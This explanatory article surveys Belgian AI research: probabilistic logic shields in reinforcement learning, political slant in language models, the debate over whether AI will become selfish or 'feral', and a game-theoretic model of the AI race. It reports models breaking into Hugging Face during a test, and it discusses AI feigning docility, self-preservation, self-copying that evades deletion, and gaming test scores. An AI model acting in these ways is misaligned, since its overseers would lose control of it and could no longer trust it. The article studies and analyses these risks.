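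One objection is that societal harm is too vague a standard to enforce. People disagree about what damages democracy, so a court deciding whether a news-ranking algorithm had damaged it would be settling a political question. Pollution in a river can be measured, but there is no similar test for the health of public debate. This is a good reason to be careful about giving everyone a right to sue, but a much weaker reason to oppose monitoring and impact assessments, which would produce some of the missing evidence.

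The Chai case also suggests that the type of harm may not be the main problem. It concerned an identifiable person, and experts in the relevant law wrote the complaints. If those complaints produced no result, a new category of harm would not help much unless regulators had the staff and will to act.

Smuha's later work concentrates on governments. The book *Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2025) is about how public authorities' use of algorithms can erode the rule of law. An official who misreads a rule makes one bad decision, but an agency that puts the same misreading into software may make thousands, which citizens still have to appeal one by one. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung draw on the book to criticise the Act for leaving too much of the checking to the companies that provide AI systems.

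### How a probabilistic logic shield works

KU Leuven's computer scientists have worked on a narrower problem, in which people can define harm in advance. Their work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and may receive a reward, such as a point for collecting a star. Its policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. Training gradually raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward, including later reward.

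An agent has to make mistakes to learn, which is fine in a video game but not on a public road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, offered an early solution, a separate component called a shield that stops the agent from breaking safety rules.

A shield of this kind treats every action as either safe or unsafe. A sensor that gives a 40% chance of fire ahead then has to report either fire or no fire, which loses useful information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the probabilities instead.

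Their shield combines sensor readings with hand-written rules in ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with probabilities. In their example, a car's sensor gives an 80% chance of an obstacle in front, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating therefore has a 72% chance of causing a crash (0.8 × 0.9) and a 28% chance of being safe.

The shield then adjusts the policy with this formula:

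new probability of an action = (old probability × probability that it is safe) ÷ (the sum of these products for all actions)

Suppose an agent would accelerate with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3. Accelerating is safe with probability 0.2, and braking with probability 0.9. Multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.14 and 0.27, which add up to 0.41. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives new probabilities of about 0.34 for accelerating and 0.66 for braking.

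The sum, 0.41, is also the agent's chance of acting safely without the shield. The shield raises this chance to 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.9, or about 0.66. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never lowers this chance if the safety probabilities are correct. The new chance equals the average of the squared safety probabilities divided by their plain average. It can't be lower than the plain average because a variance is never negative.

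But the agent in the example still accelerates about a third of the time. If all its actions were equally dangerous, the shield would change nothing. During training, Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the chance of acting safely. The penalty is about 0.42 when that chance is 0.66 and 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the agent itself learns to prefer safe actions.

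### Fewer accidents, but not none

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simple games. In Stars, the agent collects stars while avoiding stationary fires. In Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing the agent must keep a car off the grass. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps, repeated this five times, and counted every violation during training.

With slightly noisy sensors (more than 99% accurate), their agent committed 51% fewer violations than an ordinary agent without a shield and 24.5% fewer than one with an all-or-nothing shield. It also earned 4.5% and 6.5% more reward, respectively, so the added safety did not reduce performance. The results with perfect sensors were similar.

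In Car Racing, the agent with the all-or-nothing shield had 18% more violations than the agent with no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass near the car but did not account for its momentum, so an action could look safe when the car was already moving too fast to stay on the track. A shield can therefore make an agent more dangerous if the developer leaves something important out of the safety rules. Alshiekh and colleagues had already written that the main downside of shielding is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe.

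Looking further ahead would help, but the computation quickly becomes too slow. In Pacman, extending a shield's lookahead from one step to three cut violations by about 30% but raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. At four steps, each evaluation took 27 seconds, far too long for an agent that has to react to a moving ghost.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, found a way to do this with less computation. Their agent chooses between whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection, and learns from experience how safe each one is. If a manoeuvre has three steps and each is safe with probability 0.9, the whole manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

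The agent can estimate the safety of a manoeuvre without calculating every possible future. After each step, it multiplies the safety of that step by its current estimate for the rest, then moves its estimate for the manoeuvre towards the result. If the step was 0.9 safe and it rates the rest at 0.8, the target is 0.72. Over many journeys, a danger at the end of a road comes to lower the estimates at the start.

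The tests took place in a simulated city, where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its previous move, much like a car that cannot stop at once. There it committed 75% fewer violations than an agent with the 2023 shield, or 98% fewer if it had first learned its safety estimates in a separate phase. The 75% figure is more relevant to an agent that starts without experience. On a larger map, the agent with the 2023 shield committed few violations but never learned to reach its destination, while the new agent did.

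The new tests were easier than those of 2023 in one respect, because Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. Under one of their rules, stopping is always safe, which would be wrong on a motorway. They also designed the manoeuvres by hand, and suggest a realistic driving simulator as the next step.

The method suits an agent that has few possible actions and faces dangers that a sensor can detect. But a chatbot like Eliza builds its replies from thousands of possible word fragments, and whether a reply is harmful may depend on the user's state of mind and weeks of earlier messages. A developer could still write a rule that the chatbot must refer anyone who mentions suicide to a source of help, and use a second language model as the sensor. It would be much harder to write a rule against slowly drawing an anxious person deeper into his worries.

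## Ghent and VUB: political slant in language models and a model of the AI race

Researchers at Ghent University have tried to measure political slant in how language models describe people, a subtler way that chatbots may influence their users. A Ghent philosopher has disputed the idea that evolution will make AI selfish. A computer scientist at both the VUB and the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) helped develop a mathematical model of the race to build AI.

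### How language models describe 3,991 political figures

Researchers used to look for political slant in language models mainly by giving them questionnaires. But a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and few people use chatbots to fill in questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested models in a way closer to ordinary use.

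The researchers first asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, without hinting at their interest in politics. They then opened a new conversation with the same model, pasted in its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Anthropic's Claude rated its own description as neutral.

They repeated this for 3,991 people from a database of Wikipedia biographies, with 19 models and in the six official languages of the United Nations, as far as each model supported them. They also compared the descriptions with Wikipedia to check that the models had not confused anyone with a namesake.

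They labelled each person using a set of 61 political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. For each combination of model and language, they averaged the ratings of the people with each tag. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The main direction ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. The second ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world and accounted for 11.3%.

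The models' answers leaned towards China when the questions were in Chinese and were more critical of the West when the questions were in Russian. The answers also varied with the region of the model's maker, and models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the rest.

The difference was largest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the maker differ, this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

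Models from the same country differed too. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok was the least. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

### Do the ratings predict answers in real use?

The study's title is somewhat stronger than the data justify. Buyl and colleagues found that slant varies with the maker, but they did not try to identify the cause. A company might train its views into a model on purpose, or the model might pick them up from text that nobody at the company chose for its politics. There is now good evidence that the second happens. Media scripted by the Chinese state appears in the training data of language models, and training an open model on more of it makes the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more positive.

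A weakness of the method is that each model grades its own writing. If a Chinese and an American model wrote the same paragraph about a Hong Kong activist, they might still grade it differently, and the results would then show a difference in slant that a reader would not see in the text. Having people, or a single outside model, grade all the descriptions would help to separate differences in writing from differences in grading.

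Even perfect ratings of the biographies might predict little about how a model behaves in other tasks. A model that writes warmly about green politicians may still summarise a climate bill fairly, and many models avoid taking sides when asked directly about a contested issue. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026 but tested models from 2024, so its exact rankings are out of date. It left out Dutch, so it gives no direct evidence about what most Belgians read when they ask a chatbot about politics in their own language. The broad finding that the choice of model and language affects the political tone of an answer is much more reliable than any claim about a particular company.

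Buyl and colleagues argue that people disagree about what neutrality is, so a government that enforces it could end up enforcing its own views. They would rather have developers disclose the design choices that affect a model's slant than make their models neutral, and they want regulators to prevent a few models from dominating the market. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, returned to the subject in an opinion piece for Ghent University, *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?* (2026), which starts with John Milton's 1644 plea to the English Parliament against the licensing of printing.

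The worry about enforced neutrality is reasonable, but a variety of models only protects people who use more than one. Someone who asks the same chatbot everything still gets only that chatbot's slant.

### Is AI bred or naturally selected?

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher then at Ghent University, has worked on a more drastic way in which AI could acquire traits that its makers did not choose. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI. Evolution by natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some survive or reproduce more than others, and that offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three conditions, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones.

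Competition would then favor selfish systems. A company whose AI never breaks the law may lose to one whose AI only avoids getting caught breaking it, because the second AI has more options. Companies that let AI make decisions without slow human checks would also get ahead. After many generations, the most common systems would be those best at spreading and preserving themselves, even if nobody wanted this. "Selfish" here describes how a system behaves and does not require a conscious motive.

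In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI may meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dogs meet the conditions too, yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and an aggressive dog is often put down or kept from breeding. Uncontrolled selection produces selfish animals, but when people decide which animals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

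By this standard AI is domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

Competition between companies does not necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, as it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders tamed dogs without knowing anything about DNA. But breeders' ignorance also caused problems, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that were unexpectedly poisonous.

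An AI system that understood what its developers were selecting for might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need a selfish motive to do so, so the pretence cannot explain where selfishness comes from. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out other routes to the same disaster. The best-known argument for one is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running. As Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave that argument aside.

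The incidents of 2026 fit their account better than Hendrycks's, but they are not very reassuring. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was no sign that they were reproducing, or that generations of competition had made them self-preserving. OpenAI still controlled which models it trained, but not what they did during a test.

Dog breeding helps explain how this can happen. Breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they want. They selected bulldogs for flat faces, and the dogs ended up struggling to breathe, which nobody wanted. AI developers select largely for high scores on tasks and tests, so they may also get systems that reach those scores in ways nobody intended. Controlling reproduction, as breeders do, offers little protection against that.

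### Could AI go feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin to copy themselves without human supervision. Such systems would "go feral", like cats that escape and choose their own mates, and selection could then favour the most selfish ones.

In April 2026, Luc Steels, who founded the VUB's Artificial Intelligence Lab, and the Hungarian biologists Müller and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that current trends, particularly towards AI agents, may soon make AI capable of evolving in the full Darwinian sense. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warned that AI systems capable of evolving "will be particularly hard to control".

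They also argue that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Biology supports this argument. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence, and humans have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, as Boudry notes in his reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

Boudry mainly disagrees about how close this is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that developers who use variation and selection to improve prompts and models still set the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports having "left academia for the time being" but having submitted a shorter version of the reply to the journal that published the original paper.

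Boudry seems right about the present. The largest models also need a lot of expensive hardware, so they can't spread as easily as a computer virus. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened after the Quillette article. A feral model would need the same ability to get into other computers, but it would also have to copy itself, find somewhere to run and avoid deletion. A model that did all of this and left behind altered copies that did it too would be better evidence for the ecosystem scenario.

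### A race between two AI developers

Hendrycks's argument depends on competition pushing companies to cut corners. Tom Lenaerts, who had posts in ULB's Machine Learning Group and VUB's Artificial Intelligence Lab, and colleagues in England and Portugal modelled when that would happen. The Future of Life Institute, which later gave PauseAI a grant, helped fund the work.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) imagine two teams racing for a large prize, such as dominance in some area of AI. A safe team works at speed 1. A team that cuts corners works at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has won. If both teams work at the same speed, they share the prize.

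Suppose the prize is so large and so close that the cost of safety and the income along the way hardly matter. If a team that wins alone at the safe speed earns 1 per unit of time, the average earnings are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against a rival that cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1/2 | 0 |
| Team that cuts corners | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two that cut corners when 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s. If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster (s = 1.5), the threshold for p is 0.33.

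But teams may not choose what is best for both. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe conduct tends to win out if it earns more on average when a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Adding up the rows of the table gives the condition:

1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2

The right-hand side equals 3s(1 − p)/2, so p must be greater than 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, that is 0.78.

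When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, both teams would be better off if both were safe, but cutting corners spreads anyway. At p = 0.6, for example, two safe teams earn 0.5 each, while two that cut corners earn 0.3 each. But a team that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 0.6, and the rival earns nothing. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this range. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will cut corners and win.

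The table is also relevant to PauseAI's demand for a treaty. Below p = 0.67, a team gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is safe, so a treaty would need penalties. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a team that trusted its rival would rather stay safe too, so reliable inspections might be enough.

The penalties would have to be large. In Han and colleagues' model, a team that cuts corners may be caught, but it then loses only its income from that round. When the prize is big and close, this risk doesn't change either threshold. A fine under the AI Act, at up to 3% of turnover, may have the same weakness. The AI Office's power to take a model off the market comes closer to putting the prize itself at risk.

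### When regulation does harm, and for whom

Han and colleagues think forcing teams to be safe does harm when the risk p is below 0.33, because it delays the benefits of AI and the risk is too small to justify the delay. If p is 0.1, two teams that cut corners earn 0.675 each, 35% more than each of two safe teams.

This conclusion depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average earnings, which a disaster can at worst reduce to zero. That is reasonable for a failed product but makes little sense for human extinction, to which the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median chance of 5% or 10%. If the race model is taken literally, those figures fall far inside the range where regulation does harm. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster hits the rival team too, but it still left out people outside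 the race, and the thresholds for a close prize stayed the same.

The model also assumes that when a team that cuts corners has a disaster, its safe rival does not get the prize, and this assumption matters just as much. It fits a catastrophe that ruins the whole field, but an ordinary accident might leave the market to the more careful company. If disasters instead strike teams independently and a surviving team takes the whole prize, the two thresholds for s = 1.5 become about 0.58 and 0.59, and the case for regulation almost disappears. Caution is then a good strategy because a safe team can win by waiting for its rival to fail.

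The result also changes if the prize is far away, since income along the way then matters more than speed. In one of the paper's examples, two safe teams each earn 1 per round after paying for safety, while two that cut corners each earn 2 unless disaster strikes. Cutting corners is therefore better for both until p reaches 0.5. But if nobody monitors the teams, those that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move win out once p exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the teams earn less because they are too careful, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

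A regulator would therefore need to know how close the prize is, how much faster unsafe work is and how likely it is to end in disaster. Nobody has reliable figures for these in frontier AI, so the thresholds are much more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding whether to regulate a real company.

The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, calls the race "idealised" and adds that a race need not be real to do damage. If companies and governments believe they are in one, they may neglect safety to win. Persuading them that the prize is further away, or that they can share it, might help as much as a new law.

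### FARI and safety in the public interest

Both of Lenaerts's universities are behind FARI, the Brussels AI institute that asked at its conference whether the city was a capital of AI. Its previous conference included a free workshop on 18 November 2025 called "Rethinking AI Safety in the Public Interest". Delft University of Technology and the Uniarts Research Institute organised the workshop for an international network on AI policy, so it is better evidence that FARI is willing to host the subject than that the VUB or ULB research it.

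According to FARI, the organisers thought that people often define AI safety too narrowly, as a technical matter, and overlook the social and institutional settings in which AI systems operate. They wanted participants to help draw up an agenda for research and action that takes those settings into account, which would bring AI safety closer to AI ethics.

A wider definition could change the race model's results. Han and colleagues could count the losses of people who are not developing AI alongside the teams' earnings. If their losses in a disaster were several times the value of the prize, even a 10% risk would make safety the better choice for society.
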